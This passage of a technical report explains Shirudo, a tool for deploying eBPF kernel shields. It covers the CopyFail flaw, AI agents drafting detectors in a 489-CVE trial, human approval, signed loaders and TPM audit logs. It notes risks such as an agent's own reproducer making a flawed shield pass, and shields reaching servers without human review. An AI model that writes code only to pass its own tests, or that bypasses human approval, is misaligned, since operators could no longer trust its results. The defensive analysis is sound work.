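In the meantime, Cloudflare's existing monitoring, which looks for unusual chains of activity, flagged a test of the exploit within minutes, even though it had no rule for CopyFail. The security team also searched logs from the 48 hours before disclosure and found no trace of the attack. Graf and Rice call this kind of detection visibility. It would have alerted Cloudflare to an attack, but possibly after the attacker had gained root access.

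### Narrow and broad shields

A narrow shield refuses only what closely resembles the attack. It disrupts little, but an attacker may find a variant that it misses. A broad shield refuses a whole type of operation, which stops more variants but also breaks legitimate programs that need it. CopyFail offers several choices:

| Where to intervene | What the defender can check there | Legitimate work it stops | Attacks it may miss |
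|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the module | Nothing | Every program that needs the module | None through that module |
| Refuse to create AF_ALG sockets | The type of socket | All use of AF_ALG, including for unrelated algorithms | None through AF_ALG |
| Refuse to bind, except for listed programs | The calling program | Any legitimate user missing from the list | An attack from inside a listed program |
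| Refuse to bind to authencesn | The algorithm's name | Programs that use authencesn through AF_ALG | An attack through another algorithm that also writes past its output |
| Watch the write itself | The exact position and length | None | Few, but eBPF can only report them |

Refusing to create the socket takes only a few lines of code and requires little knowledge of the flaw. A check on the algorithm's name is narrower, but its author must be confident that authencesn is the only algorithm that writes where it shouldn't. The author would have to review the other algorithms to know this, because the 2017 optimization relied on every algorithm to stay within bounds. Cloudflare didn't need that review because it blocked every algorithm for any program not on its list of allowed programs.

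The list identifies programs by file path, which is poor proof of identity. An attacker who can start a listed program may also be able to make it load their code, and the shield would then permit the call. How serious this is depends on who is allowed to run the program.

As the last row of the table shows, the best place to recognize an attack is often deep in the kernel, but the places where eBPF can refuse an operation are mostly near the surface. A shield may therefore be broad because no hook allows a narrower one. Fastabend and colleagues give the example of CopyFail, which defenders can stop by blocking socket creation but observe "much deeper in the stack", many function calls further in. They found that turning a detector into a shield often means widening its scope, with increasingly aggressive side effects, and that a human has to judge whether the result is worth having.

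Blocking a whole feature causes little disruption when almost nobody uses it. Biggers (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, a message to a security mailing list, quotes the view that AF_ALG is "a massive, largely pointless attack surface" that has caused regular CVEs since 2010. If that is right, blocking the whole interface is better than a precise shield, because it also protects against future flaws in AF_ALG. But Cloudflare had a service that needed the interface, and its engineers found in a test data centre that removing the module would break things. Whether a broad shield is acceptable therefore depends on the machines it will run on.

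### Observing before enforcing

A defender can measure how much a shield would disrupt a system by first running it in observe mode, where it records each match and returns 0, so the operation goes ahead. Each record shows an operation that the shield would have stopped in enforce mode, where the same program at the same hook returns an error code and the kernel refuses the operation. The kernel documentation's example mentions, at a single line of code, that the program can either refuse the operation or write information for an audit.

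Linuxiac reports that Shirudo's operators can check how a shield affects running applications before they enforce it. They do this by monitoring alone, according to oaoage's *OpenAI と Cisco が Shirudo を公開。再起動なしで脆弱性の経路を塞ぐオープンソース* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's announcement.

Cloudflare followed the same order with two separate tools. On the afternoon of 30 April, it used an eBPF monitoring tool to see which programs were opening AF_ALG sockets. Within hours it had data from hundreds of thousands of servers and had found only one legitimate user, an internal service. The engineers could then block the sockets broadly, with very few exceptions. A company that found fifty legitimate users might have chosen a narrower shield, or accepted more risk until it could reboot.

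An afternoon of counting can miss a job that runs once a month. A large fleet partly makes up for this, because a job that is rare on one server will probably be running on at least one of a hundred thousand, unless every server runs it on the same day. The count also doesn't show how a program would respond to a refusal. Some would switch to their own encryption code and carry on, while others would crash.

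Observe mode measures only the harm a shield would do to normal work. To learn whether the shield stops the attack, the operator must run a reproducer against it in enforce mode, preferably with variants of the known exploit. A shield in observe mode blocks nothing, so the machine stays exposed until the operator switches to enforce mode. With two exploits already public, Cloudflare observed for an afternoon and began to enforce that evening.

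## How do AI agents write shields, and how often do they succeed?

Cloudflare's engineers spent a night drafting one eBPF program against CopyFail. Shirudo's developers want AI agents to write such programs much faster and for many more flaws. By October 2026 they had tried this on 489 vulnerabilities. The AI-written programs could detect attacks on 317 of them (65%), but the developers had only 30 verified programs that could block an attack.

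### The agent's loop

Fastabend and colleagues outline a loop in which an agent takes in data, generates test cases and writes the mitigation. With the testing and approval that Zorz describes, the work goes roughly like this:

1. The agent gathers public information about the flaw. The developers give the example of lore, the archive of the kernel's mailing lists, where programmers discuss bugs and post patches. If a patch adds a line that rejects messages longer than 256 bytes, then longer messages probably trigger the flaw. Without a patch, the agent has to work from a written disclosure or a captured exploit.
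2. It builds a reproducer and runs it on a test machine with the faulty kernel. The reproducer should trigger the flaw there but not on a patched kernel, if one exists. If it triggers something on both, the agent has probably found a different bug.
3. It picks a hook and writes an eBPF program for it, either a detector or a shield.
4. It loads the program on the test machine. If the verifier rejects the program, the agent reads the error log and tries again. Once the program loads, the agent runs the reproducer and then ordinary traffic. A program that misses the attack or disrupts normal work goes back for another revision.
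5. It hands the program and the test results to the operator. A person decides whether to use the program, and the operator signs the package.

Much of this work suits an agent because the agent can check its progress. The verifier accepts a program or rejects it with an explanation, and the agent can test whether the reproducer sets off the detector. Ordinary traffic is a weaker test, because no test machine gets every kind of traffic that a company's servers do.

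Letting one agent write both the reproducer and the shield is also risky. Suppose the agent concludes that only long messages trigger a flaw, when a zero-length message triggers it too. Its reproducer will send a long message, its shield will block long messages, and the test will pass. An exploit written by someone else would be a better check. Fastabend and colleagues say they often put the reproducer in the same package as the eBPF program for testing and debugging, which at least lets a reviewer see what the agent tested.

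Attackers build reproducers from fresh patches too. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studies AI agents doing this for kernel flaws that are already public. Once a patch is out, attackers and defenders can therefore start from the same patch with similar tools. The attacker needs one working exploit, while the defender still has to write a shield, test it against normal use and get it approved.

To help agents through the loop, the developers designed Shirudo's tools to take and return structured data, which an agent can process more reliably than text formatted for people. They also built the source code from small pieces, called gadgets, so that an agent can keep the relevant parts in its context, the limited amount of text a language model can work with at once.

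### Code or policy

A policy in Tetragon, Shirudo's predecessor, is a structured text file. It specifies a kernel function, the arguments to inspect, the conditions to look for and the action to take, such as killing the process. Tetragon's own eBPF programs enforce the policy.

Graf and Rice write that the first attempts at AI-driven defence gave agents policy languages, consoles and configuration files. They call this a natural first step but say it limits what agents can do. They write that an agent "doesn't mind reverse engineering several million lines of assembly code". Shirudo therefore has no policy language. Borkmann and Fastabend write in the abstract for their conference talk that this is deliberate, "because agents work far better with code directly".

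Part of this argument is about what a policy can express. A rule such as "refuse AF_ALG sockets, except for these programs" fits easily into a policy because it only compares values with a list. Checking whether CopyFail's four-byte write goes past the end of the output is harder, because the program has to follow pointers through kernel memory, add up lengths and compare the result with another number it has read. If a policy language lacks one of those operations, someone has to add it and install the new version on every machine before anyone can use the rule. An agent that writes code can include the check the same day.

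The other part, as Wheatley reports it, is Graf's view that policy languages and consoles made for people are too slow for agents. This is less convincing, because a policy may be only twenty lines long, and a language model can write that in seconds. A fair test would have agents block the same flaws once with Tetragon policies and once with code, but the developers' 489-flaw trial included no such comparison.

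Policies are easier for people to review. A security engineer who has never written C can read a policy that blocks AF_ALG for all but one program, and can see the exception on its own line. A bad policy can do damage only through the actions that the policy language offers. Because every Tetragon user runs the same underlying programs, someone is likely to find a bug in them.

The same rule in C might fill a page. The code has to find the type of socket in the kernel's data structures, work out the path of the calling program, compare that path with the list and return the right number. A reviewer has to check every step. For example, if the code compares only the first sixteen characters, the shield will let through any program whose path starts with the same sixteen characters as a listed one. The verifier would accept this faulty shield, and the shield would still block the usual exploit,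 so neither check would reveal the mistake.

People who favor code can argue that thorough testing, or review by a second AI agent, could make up for code being harder to read. Shirudo's gadgets might also help if a company approves the common ones once and then reviews only what is new.

Shields may also gain less from code than detectors do. Near the surface of the kernel, where eBPF can most often refuse an operation, the useful conditions tend to be simple, such as the type of socket, the algorithm or the program. Many of these could be written as a policy instead of code. When a company urgently needs a broad shield, a short policy that several people can review quickly might be the better choice, but Shirudo's developers have decided not to offer that option.

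### The trial on 489 vulnerabilities

Fastabend and colleagues prepared their results for the Linux Plumbers Conference, a meeting of kernel developers held in October 2026. They had scanned the CVEs from June to September for those that were of high severity and reproducible, which left 489. A language model then generated a detector for each. The outcomes were as follows:

| Outcome | CVEs | Share |
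|---|---|---|
| Detector loaded and passed a health check and the reproducers | 317 | 64.8% |
| Loading failed because a module was missing | 89 | 18.2% |
| Verifier rejected the program, and the problem remained unresolved | 34 | 7.0% |
| Function for the hook was inlined or otherwise missing | 22 | 4.5% |
| Model produced no program because the source reference was unknown | 20 | 4.1% |
| Kernel refused to attach the program | 7 | 1.4% |

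The developers don't define the health check, but it presumably tested whether the machine still worked with the detector loaded. Passing the reproducers presumably means that the detector reported the attack when a reproducer ran.

Missing modules caused 89 of the 172 failures. For example, a test machine without a particular graphics card may never load the module for that card's driver, so a detector for a flaw in the driver can't attach, however good it is. Excluding those 89 cases raises the success rate to 79%.

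If the kernel module containing a flaw isn't installed, the machine doesn't have the flaw and needs no detector, but if the module is installed and not yet loaded, the machine may be exposed without a detector, as with CopyFail. The developers' count doesn't separate these cases. They selected flaws that could be reproduced, so someone had presumably triggered these 89 on a kernel that had the modules.

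Some of the verifier's 34 rejections may have been safe programs, because the verifier accepts only what it can prove safe. For example, a program may check that a length is below 256 and then use the length to read memory. If the compiler keeps two copies of the length, and the program checks one but uses the other for the read, the verifier may fail to apply the limit to the second copy. The agent then has to rearrange code whose logic was already correct. The word "unresolved" in the results suggests that the model had a chance to repair its programs and succeeded with others.

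The 22 inlined or missing functions appear in the source code the agent reads, but not as separate functions in the running kernel. The compiler may have inlined them, or the kernel's version or configuration may not include them. An agent could avoid some of these failures by first checking the running kernel's list of functions. If the name isn't there, the agent could attach to a caller instead, or to an offset inside the caller, which would tie the detector to one kernel build.

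In seven cases, the kernel refused to attach the program. The developers don't say why, but the kernel could have forbidden kprobes on the target function, or the offset could have fallen in the middle of an instruction. In the 20 cases without a program, the model apparently couldn't connect the CVE to a place in the source code.

A Tetragon policy would also fail if it pointed to a missing module or an inlined function, but the verifier would rarely reject it, because Tetragon's ready-made programs have already passed. So having the model write code instead of a policy causes failures for about 7% of the flaws, which is a small drawback if code lets agents write detectors that a policy couldn't express.

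The trial covered perhaps one in eight of the kernel CVEs fixed in those four months, which would total about 4,000 at the 33 fixes a day that the developers cite. (This assumes that all 489 flaws in the trial were kernel flaws, as the types of failure suggest.) The trial included only reproducible flaws. Those that nobody had managed to trigger are harder for an agent because it can't test its work. But somebody can trigger any flaw that attackers are using, so the sample may resemble the urgent cases more than it resembles kernel CVEs in general, provided that defenders can get the exploit or build their own.

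### What the developers didn't report

The biggest omission is false alarms. A detector that raised an alert for every network message would pass its reproducer, because the malicious message would also trigger an alert. Even a small error rate can produce many false alarms at a busy hook. If a server calls a function 10,000 times a second and the detector is wrong once in a million calls, that server raises a false alarm every 100 seconds. Two thousand such servers would raise 20 a second. If the team then turned the detector into a shield, the kernel would block a legitimate operation for each false alarm.

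A detector can also be too narrow. If it recognizes an exploit by an accidental feature, such as the exact length of its message, it passes the test but misses variants that lack that feature. The results don't include tests with variants.

Fastabend and colleagues don't name the model, either, or say what a detector cost, how long it took, how many attempts the model had or how much help people gave it. The time matters most, since Shirudo's purpose is speed. They write that mitigations have to come "at the speed of agents". A 65% success rate would support that goal much better if each detector took ten minutes than if each took two days and an expert's help.

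The developers ran the trial themselves and titled the slide "First experimental results". They listed the failures by type, which makes the figures more useful than a single success rate.

### From 317 detectors to 30 shields

The developers called it "an open question" how many of the 317 working detectors can become mitigations. They had 30 verified mitigations at the time, equal to 9% of those detectors and 6% of the 489 flaws.

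The developers don't say how many mitigations they attempted, so neither percentage is a success rate. If 30 of 40 attempts worked, agents are good at this, but 30 of 317 would mean that agents mostly fail or that the kernel mostly lacks suitable hooks. The developers also don't explain how they verified the 30, or how many had side effects that a company would accept.

A mitigation often has to be broader than the detector, as with CopyFail. Consider a driver that can be tricked into releasing the same piece of memory twice. A detector can record each release and report the second one, but a mitigation has to prevent the second release, and there may be no hook where eBPF can do that. The nearest point it can block might be when a program opens the device, which would stop everyone from using it. That does no harm on a server that never uses the device, but on an engineer's workstation it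 could disable hardware the engineer needs.

Only someone who knows the machines can say which of these applies. An agent can help by counting the machines that use the device, but it can't decide alone how much lost work the company would accept to remove the risk.

The remaining 287 detectors still have some use, because a security team can learn from an alert that attackers have reached its machines and which ones to isolate or reboot first. But an attack on the kernel can succeed within a fraction of a second, and an attacker with root access may then try to switch off the monitoring. These numbers support LeMagIT's headline, which says that Shirudo is still far from stopping every attack.

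If attackers picked their targets at random from the 489 flaws, the 30 mitigations would cover about one target in sixteen. The real share could be lower, because the developers may have started with the easiest flaws, which aren't necessarily the ones attackers prefer. It could also be higher, because a company under attack would probably accept side effects that it would normally reject, so more of the detectors might be acceptable as shields.

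### Related research

Other researchers have studied parts of the loop separately. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) examines the kind of failure behind the trial's 34 rejections. It tests bpfix, a tool that gives a language model a diagnosis of the problem instead of the verifier's raw log. The paper introduces a benchmark for this test, bpfix-bench, with 75 faulty eBPF programs to repair. The researchers built 40 of them around a proof that the verifier requires, and cut down the other 35 from open-source projects, including Cilium, Isovalent's networking software.

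In each task, a model receives the faulty program with either the raw log or the diagnosis, and writes a repair. One mode allows a single attempt. In the other, if the first attempt fails, the model can try once more after seeing why, as an agent in Shirudo's loop could. A repair counts only if the verifier accepts it and it passes tests of the program's behavior. The tests matter because the easiest way to satisfy the verifier is often to delete the line it rejects. A detector repaired that way would load without an error but might never report anything.

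The main model in this research was Qwen3.6 27B, and the researchers also ran GLM 5.2 and the much smaller Qwen2.5 3B. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the benchmark is useful for Shirudo mainly because it distinguishes a program that loads from one that works. The 489-flaw trial used reproducers to make that distinction.

Finding the right place in the source code is a separate problem, which may explain the 20 flaws for which the model wrote nothing. *LLM-Driven Kernel Evolution* (2025) summarizes a benchmark by Zhou and colleagues in which AI agents had to locate kernel bugs. The agents showed potential but also "substantial reliability gaps". The paper also describes CrashFixer, an agent by Mathai and colleagues that reasons over the kernel's record of a crash and proposes a patch. Writing a patch is harder than writing a shield in one respect, because a patch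 has to make the code work properly and not just refuse the dangerous case. But a patch can change any line of code, while a shield depends on the hooks that exist.

Results for ordinary software are a poor guide to either job. *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026), a paper on repairing the Linux kernel, cites a 2023 paper by Xia and Zhang in which ChatGPT fixed 162 of 337 bugs, or 48%, for $0.42 each. Those bugs were in ordinary programs, which are far easier to build and test than a kernel. Models have also improved so much since 2023 that the percentage is of little use for judging today's agents.

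A shield that works on one kernel build may need changes to work on others. *MigGPT* (2025) uses language models for a similar task, adapting patches that Linux never adopted so they work on a different kernel version. Adapting a shield should be easier than writing one, because the agent already has a working example and a reproducer. The developers could usefully test this next, since their published results don't show how many of the 317 detectors work on more than one build.

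### Human approval

Wheatley writes that loading a finished shield may take milliseconds, but also mentions trying it out in monitoring mode, which took Cloudflare an afternoon.

As an invented example, suppose an agent takes 20 minutes to write and test a shield, the team then watches it in observe mode for three hours, and a reviewer takes an hour to approve it. Loading adds only a few milliseconds on each machine, so the total is about four hours and 20 minutes. Removing the reviewer would save less than a quarter of that. As long as a company insists on watching real traffic first, approval is unlikely to be the only slow step and may not be the slowest.

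Cisco promises to move away from "human-paced policy updates" but also to keep people in control. If a person must approve every shield, that step will stay human-paced, and whether this matters depends on the number of shields. The trial's 489 flaws come to about four a day. If each review took an hour, one person could finish a day's reviews in half a working day. At 33 a day, the rate for all kernel fixes, the reviews would take four people full time, and they would probably start approving shields without reading them closely.

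A company could reduce the review load by having a person check only the shields that could interrupt real work. It might deploy detectors automatically, since they block nothing, and approve in advance any shield that blocks a feature none of its machines use. Borkmann and Fastabend describe the agent as working "in a close loop with the operator", which is compatible with this approach.

Shirudo's design doesn't force anyone to read a shield's code. In the workflow that Fastabend and colleagues describe, marking a new version in the code repository causes the package to be built and published, and machines can then fetch it automatically. According to Bisi, the signature proves who built the code and that nobody has tampered with it. It doesn't prove that the shield is any good or that a person has looked at it. If a company lets its agent mark new versions and signs the results automatically,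 a shield can go from the agent to every server with no human involved.

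## How does a machine decide which shields to load?

Servers that fetch and load shields without human review need a way to reject code their owner didn't send. A shield runs inside the kernel, so an attacker who could load eBPF programs through the same channel could hide files and network connections, record passwords or remove the real shields.

Shirudo's developers assume that the attacker may already have root. Normally root can load any eBPF program that passes the verifier and remove any that is running. CopyFail gave root to anyone who could run a program, and a defence that root can switch off is of little use after such an attack. Shirudo therefore seals its files and programs, Borkmann and Fastabend write, "in order to defend against untrusted root tampering with bpf". This is possible because root is only a user account, and its programs still have to send requests to the kernel,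 which can refuse them. Root can also tamper with the kernel in other ways, such as by loading a kernel module, and the machine's owner has to block those separately.

### Why the operator can't just sign the shield

Software publishers usually prove where their code came from with a digital signature. The publisher keeps a private key secret, and every recipient has the matching public key. A hash function reduces the code to a digest, a short number that changes if even one byte of the code changes. The publisher uses the private key to compute a signature from the digest. A recipient recomputes the digest and uses the public key to check that the signature matches it.

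This works only if the recipient checks the same bytes that the publisher signed, and most eBPF programs change on their way into the kernel. Linux kernel documentation's *BPF signing* lists four kinds of change:

- The program refers to its maps by numbers that the kernel assigns at load time, so the numbers differ on every run.
- Linux adjusts the positions of data fields to match the running kernel.
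- References to the kernel's own functions and variables become identifiers or addresses, which also depend on the running kernel.
- The program's global variables become maps, which the loading software creates and fills.

Suppose a shield reads a field that is 24 bytes into a record on the build machine but 32 bytes in on the server. The operator signs a program that contains the number 24, but the kernel receives one that contains 32. The signature doesn't match, even though nobody has tampered with the program. The operator could build and sign a version for each kernel in advance, but the map numbers would still be wrong.

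Some programs need none of these changes. Publishers can sign those directly, according to *BPF Signing*, slides by Singh, who added signing to the kernel.

### The signed loader

For other programs, Linux makes the changes after it has checked the signature. The operator signs a small eBPF program, the loader, together with a map that contains the shield in unfinished form. Once the kernel has verified both, the loader runs inside the kernel, makes the changes there and loads the shield. The documentation writes the signature as:

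Sig(I_loader || D_meta)

I_loader is the loader's instruction sequence. D_meta is the contents of the metadata map, which holds the shield's programs, descriptions of its own maps, their initial values and a list of the changes to make. The symbol || joins the two end to end, and Sig is the signature over the result.

Both parts consist of the same bytes on every machine. The loader only makes a fixed series of requests to the kernel, so it has no field positions to adjust, and it refers to the metadata map by its place in a list instead of by a number that changes on each run. The metadata is plain data that stays the same until the kernel has accepted the signature. In the example above, it contains the 24 and a record of which field that number refers to, and the 32 replaces the 24 after the signature is accepted.

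The kernel trusts the finished shield because a verified loader made it from verified data, so it never checks a signature on the shield itself. The verifier still checks the shield for safety, as it would any other program.

Loading goes through these steps:

1. Software on the target creates the metadata map, marks it as exclusive to the loader, fills it and freezes it.
2. The software passes the loader to the kernel, along with the signature, a reference to the map and the name of the keyring that holds the public key.
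3. The kernel appends the map's contents to the loader's instructions and verifies the signature over the whole. It rejects the load if the map is not both frozen and exclusive.
4. A BPF LSM program decides whether the load may continue.
5. The verifier checks the loader for safety. From this point, the kernel refuses to let the loader use any map that the signature doesn't cover.
6. The loader runs and installs the shield.

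Freezing the map stops ordinary programs, even those run by root, from changing its contents. Otherwise an attacker could wait for the kernel to approve the map and then swap in a different program before the loader ran. Blaise Boscaccy gives this reason for freezing maps in Hornet, a rival proposal for checking eBPF signatures.

Another eBPF program could still write to a frozen map, so the map must also be exclusive. An exclusive map carries the digest of one program, and the kernel lets only a program with that digest use it. Here that program is the loader, which has to write to the map while it runs.

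Singh's slides describe an earlier design in which the loader contained a digest of the metadata and used it to check the metadata when it ran. Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, reports that Singh's patches went into Linux 6.18 but left some developers dissatisfied. One weakness was that the kernel approved the loader before anything had checked the metadata, so a security policy applied at that point couldn't take into account whether the whole package was authentic. In the reworked version, which Fastabend and colleagues list among recent additions to the kernel, one signature check covers both the loader and the metadata.

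### From verdict to refusal

The kernel records each eBPF program as unsigned or verified. It rejects a program with a bad signature, but by default it accepts one with no signature, so an attacker could get past the check by leaving the signature off.

Shirudo attaches a BPF LSM program to the hook for loading eBPF programs, where it can read the signature check's verdict and refuse anything unsigned. According to Bisi's summary of the documentation, Shirudo restricts loads from ordinary programs to signed loaders after the machine finishes starting up.

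The Linux kernel documentation includes a sample policy of this kind. It refuses unsigned programs, accepts only certain keys and logs each decision. It permits loads from inside the kernel because a signed loader could not otherwise install its shield, which has no signature of its own. The policy doesn't log loads with bad signatures, because those fail before the hook runs. An operator who wants to know about attempts to load forged shields has to log those failures elsewhere.

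Oracle tested the signature check on Linux 6.18 with a program that prints a message whenever a process asks for its own ID number. Oracle signed two copies with different keys, A and B, and only A's public key was in the keyring. The copy signed with A loaded and printed its message. The kernel refused the copy signed with B and returned an error that means it found no matching key. The test included no policy against unsigned programs, so an unsigned copy would presumably have loaded.

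A policy that requires everyone to sign their eBPF programs can break legitimate software. Singh names Cilium and bpftrace, which generate such programs on the machine while they run. An administrator who types a short bpftrace program to investigate a slow disk can't wait for an operator to sign it. Cilium comes from Isovalent, so the engineers behind Shirudo face this problem themselves.

Singh suggests several ways around this. The machine could create a temporary key, have a signing service approve it, sign its own programs and then destroy the private half so that nobody can sign more. It could also accept unsigned programs if the software that loads them comes from a disk partition that the kernel protects against changes. Singh warns that if the partition also contains a general-purpose tool such as bpftool, an attacker could use it to load anything.

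According to the kernel documentation, a valid signature establishes "origin and integrity, not safety", so the targets will accept a harmful shield if the operator has signed it. An attacker who steals the private key can also sign shields that the targets will accept.

### The sealed keyring

Oracle's test used a session keyring, which stores keys for a login session and lets the user add more at any time. An attacker with root could add key B to this kind of keyring, and the kernel would then accept key B's signatures. Signature checks can stop such an attacker only if root can't add keys to the trusted list.

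Linux already has keyrings that are harder to change. These keyrings mostly serve other purposes, such as checking kernel modules, and some of their keys come with the kernel while others come from the machine's firmware. Fastabend and colleagues describe a new one, the BPF keyring, specifically for signed eBPF loaders. By default it is empty and sealed from boot, so nobody can add a key. To use it, an operator starts the machine with a boot option that leaves the keyring open. Early in start-up, systemd, the program that starts most other software on Linux, adds the operator's public key and seals the keyring. After that, even root can't add a key until the next reboot.

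An attacker with root might exploit this at boot by changing the start-up files, rebooting the machine and adding a key of their own before the seal. The owner can make this harder by keeping those files on a partition that the kernel protects. Bisi reports that Shirudo also records key changes in the machine's security chip, which lets the owner notice the extra key afterwards.

The developers intend the BPF keyring for normal operation and a user or session key for staging, where a team tests shields before release. The kernel's signing now also supports ML-DSA, a signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. The developers connect this with Google's 2029 target for moving to such methods.

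### Labels on files and links

An attacker who can't load an eBPF program might still be able to remove one. A kernel object called a link usually keeps an eBPF program attached to its hook. Shirudo keeps its links as entries in a special file system, so they persist after the software that created them exits. Root could ordinarily delete such an entry like any other file, which would detach the shield.

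To prevent this, Shirudo puts a label named security.bpf.shirudo on its own program file, its active links and everything it stores, including the upatches. The label is an extended attribute, a named value that Linux stores with a file but separately from its contents. A BPF LSM program stops software without the label from accessing labeled objects and from adding or changing the label. If root runs the ordinary delete command on a shield's link, the kernel blocks it because the command has no label.

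Labels avoid a weakness of file paths, which Cloudflare's CopyFail shield used to identify permitted programs. One file can have several paths, and an attacker can add more by linking to it. A rule about one path may not cover the others, but the file's label is the same on every path. Recent kernels can also label a new file before any other program can see it, so an attacker has no chance to open it before it is labelled.

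The labels matter all the more because, at the time of the developers' talk in October 2026, the signature did not yet cover attaching or removing a shield. The signed loader loaded the shield and then handed it to ordinary software, which attached it to the hook. A shield could therefore pass the signature check and protect nothing because the software failed to attach it. For both attachment and removal, the owner had to rely on Shirudo's software and the labels that protect it. The developers want the signed loader to also create the link that attaches the shield, and they plan to handle detaching and unloading inside the kernel in a similar way.

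These protections work only once they are loaded, so the start-up order matters. Shirudo first loads the BPF LSM program, which enforces the labels and controls all eBPF requests, including those from root. It then applies the upatches. If the upatches came first, an attacker's program could load before the LSM program and interfere with them. Any eBPF program that loads before the LSM program escapes its check, so the developers want Shirudo to start early in the boot process and stay on.

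### From Beefile to server

The invented company with two thousand servers from the start of this account shows how an upatch reaches a target. Its team has finished a shield that refuses overlong network messages. A Beefile, stored alongside the source code, is a build file that lists everything the package needs. When the team marks a new version in its code repository, the build system compiles the shield, generates the loader and the metadata, and signs the two together. A single command in the standard tool bpftool can generate and sign them and compute the loader's digest for the exclusive map. The package then contains the signed upatch, a manifest that describes it, and any extra files, such as the reproducer.

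The build system publishes the package to an OCI (Open Container Initiative) registry. The initiative sets standards for the software containers that many companies use, so a company may already run a suitable registry. Fastabend and colleagues also mention Amazon's S3 storage service and the package store Artifactory.

Each server pulls new packages from the registry instead of having them pushed to it. The developers call this design "agentless", where "agent" means a management program that runs permanently on every machine, not an AI agent. Bisi writes that a target has no such program and no open network connection point, so an attacker on the network has nothing to connect to. Pulling packages does cause a short delay. If servers check the registry every ten minutes, a new shield waits five minutes on average before a server finds it.

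The server learns what to fetch from the tree manifest, an append-only list of operations. Each entry adds or deletes one upatch and has a sequence number higher than the one before. It also contains a selector, which determines the machines it applies to, and the package's location and digest. The company's list might end like this:

| Number | Operation | Selector | Server with kernel build A | Server with kernel build B |
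|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Add message shield, version 1 | All servers | Loads it | Loads it |
| 42 | Add driver detector | Build A only | Loads it | Skips it |
| 43 | Add message shield, version 2 | All servers | Loads it | Loads it |
| 44 | Delete message shield, version 1 | All servers | Removes it | Removes it |

Every server stores the number of the last entry it processed. If a server was switched off after entry 41 and the list has since reached 44, it processes the three missing entries in order and ends up with the same shields as other servers of its type. The driver detector needs a selector for one kernel build because it attaches at an offset.

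The company adds version 2 before deleting version 1, because the opposite order would briefly leave servers without either version. If version 2 disrupted normal traffic, the company would append entries that restore version 1 and delete version 2. It wouldn't erase entry 43, because that wouldn't undo the change on servers that had already processed it.

An old, faulty version of a shield still has a valid signature, so an attacker who controlled the registry could offer it in place of the new one. The server would detect the swap because the old file wouldn't match the digest in the list. Sequence numbers also let a server detect an outdated list, such as one that ends at 41 when the server has already reached 44.

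Neither check helps if an attacker prevents a server from receiving new entries. The server would stay at 44 and appear up to date while the rest of the fleet moved to 50. The operator could spot this by comparing the servers' numbers. Targets can send status reports to a collector outside the machine. In the slides, an eBPF program copies a shield's counts into a small block of memory, and a script converts them to OpenTelemetry, a common format for monitoring data, and sends them over the network.

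Bisi reports that software outside the kernel verifies upatches for Java applications, and that the Java runtime then loads them. The kernel's signature check, with its frozen maps and sealed keyring, therefore doesn't apply to these upatches, which are the type OpenAI and Cisco used in their launch test.

### The TPM record

Months after an attack, a company may want to know whether a server had a particular shield on the day it happened. Ordinary logs are weak evidence, because an attacker with root can edit them. Shirudo therefore also records its operations in the server's Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with a few registers that software can't set to arbitrary values.

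Software can change such a register only by extending it or by restarting the machine, which clears it. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server* describes the rule for extending it. The chip joins the old value and the new measurement and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value || digest of the event)

H is the hash function. A toy version with two-digit numbers shows how this works. Multiply the old value by 7, add the event's digest, and keep the last two digits. Suppose the register starts at 0 and Shirudo records three events:

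| Event | Digest | Calculation | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shirudo starts | 17 | 7 × 0 + 17 = 17 | 17 |
| Shield loads | 42 | 7 × 17 + 42 = 161 | 61 |
| Shield unloads | 58 | 7 × 61 + 58 = 485 | 85 |

Shirudo also keeps a log of the events, because nobody can work them out from the number 85 alone. Suppose an attacker manages to unload the shield and deletes the third line of the log to hide it. Anyone who recalculates the number from the remaining lines gets 61, which doesn't match the 85 on the chip. Reordering the events would also cause a mismatch, since recording the unloading before the loading gives 81.

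In the toy version, the attacker could repair the mismatch by recording a fake event with the digest 66, which takes the register from 85 back to 61. With a real hash function, finding an event that leads to a chosen value is practically impossible.

To check a server from outside, an auditor requests the log and a quote, which is a copy of the register's value that the TPM has signed with a private key only the TPM holds. The auditor verifies the signature and recalculates the value from the log. If the result matches the quote, nobody has deleted, altered or reordered an entry. The auditor can then compare the digests in the log with those of the upatches that the operator published. This reveals a shield that never loaded, one that somebody removed early, or an upatch that the operator didn't make. Bisi writes that operators can do this offline, and that the record includes changes to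 the tree manifest as well as loading, unloading and key changes.

A matching log can still be misleading. *Attestation Security*, the documentation for Keylime, an open-source tool for such audits, notes that a TPM doesn't authenticate the software that sends it events, so any program with access to the chip can add one. An attacker with root might extend the register with a false "shield loaded" event and add the matching line to the log before the auditor receives it. Shirudo could prevent this by denying other programs access to the chip, but its developers' slides don't mention such a rule.

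Shirudo also checks the record before each operation. If the chain doesn't match, it refuses the operation and treats the machine as tainted. This is cautious, because a mismatch suggests tampering, but the machine then gets no new shields until somebody investigates. An attacker who can reach the TPM could exploit this by extending the register without adding a line to the log. This would be easy to notice, but on a large fleet it could block an urgent shield on many servers at once.

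The kernel produces the record, so an attacker who controlled the kernel could disable a shield without recording the event, and the log would still match. An auditor therefore also has to check what the machine booted. According to Keylime's documentation, the firmware on a typical server records a digest of the bootloader in the TPM, and the bootloader records a digest of the kernel before starting it. The auditor compares these with the digests of known good versions. This can reveal a modified kernel at boot, but not an attack on the running kernel.

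On a rented cloud server, the TPM is usually software that the cloud provider runs. Manufacturers certify physical TPMs, but virtual ones have no certification programme, according to Keylime's documentation. A company that audits its cloud servers this way generally has to rely on the provider's assurance that the virtual TPM works correctly.

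## What did the Java4Shell test show?

In the launch test, the shield protected a running Elasticsearch server against Java4Shell, a Java flaw that had become public six days earlier. But the shield was almost certainly a Java program, not an eBPF one, so the test is weak evidence that the kernel technology that makes up most of Shirudo works.

### A memory error in Java

Java programs run inside a Java virtual machine (JVM), which manages their memory. Whenever a program writes to an array, a row of values in memory, the JVM checks that the write stays within the array. This protects Java code from the overflows common in languages such as C. But the JVM itself includes C and assembly code, which doesn't get these automatic checks.

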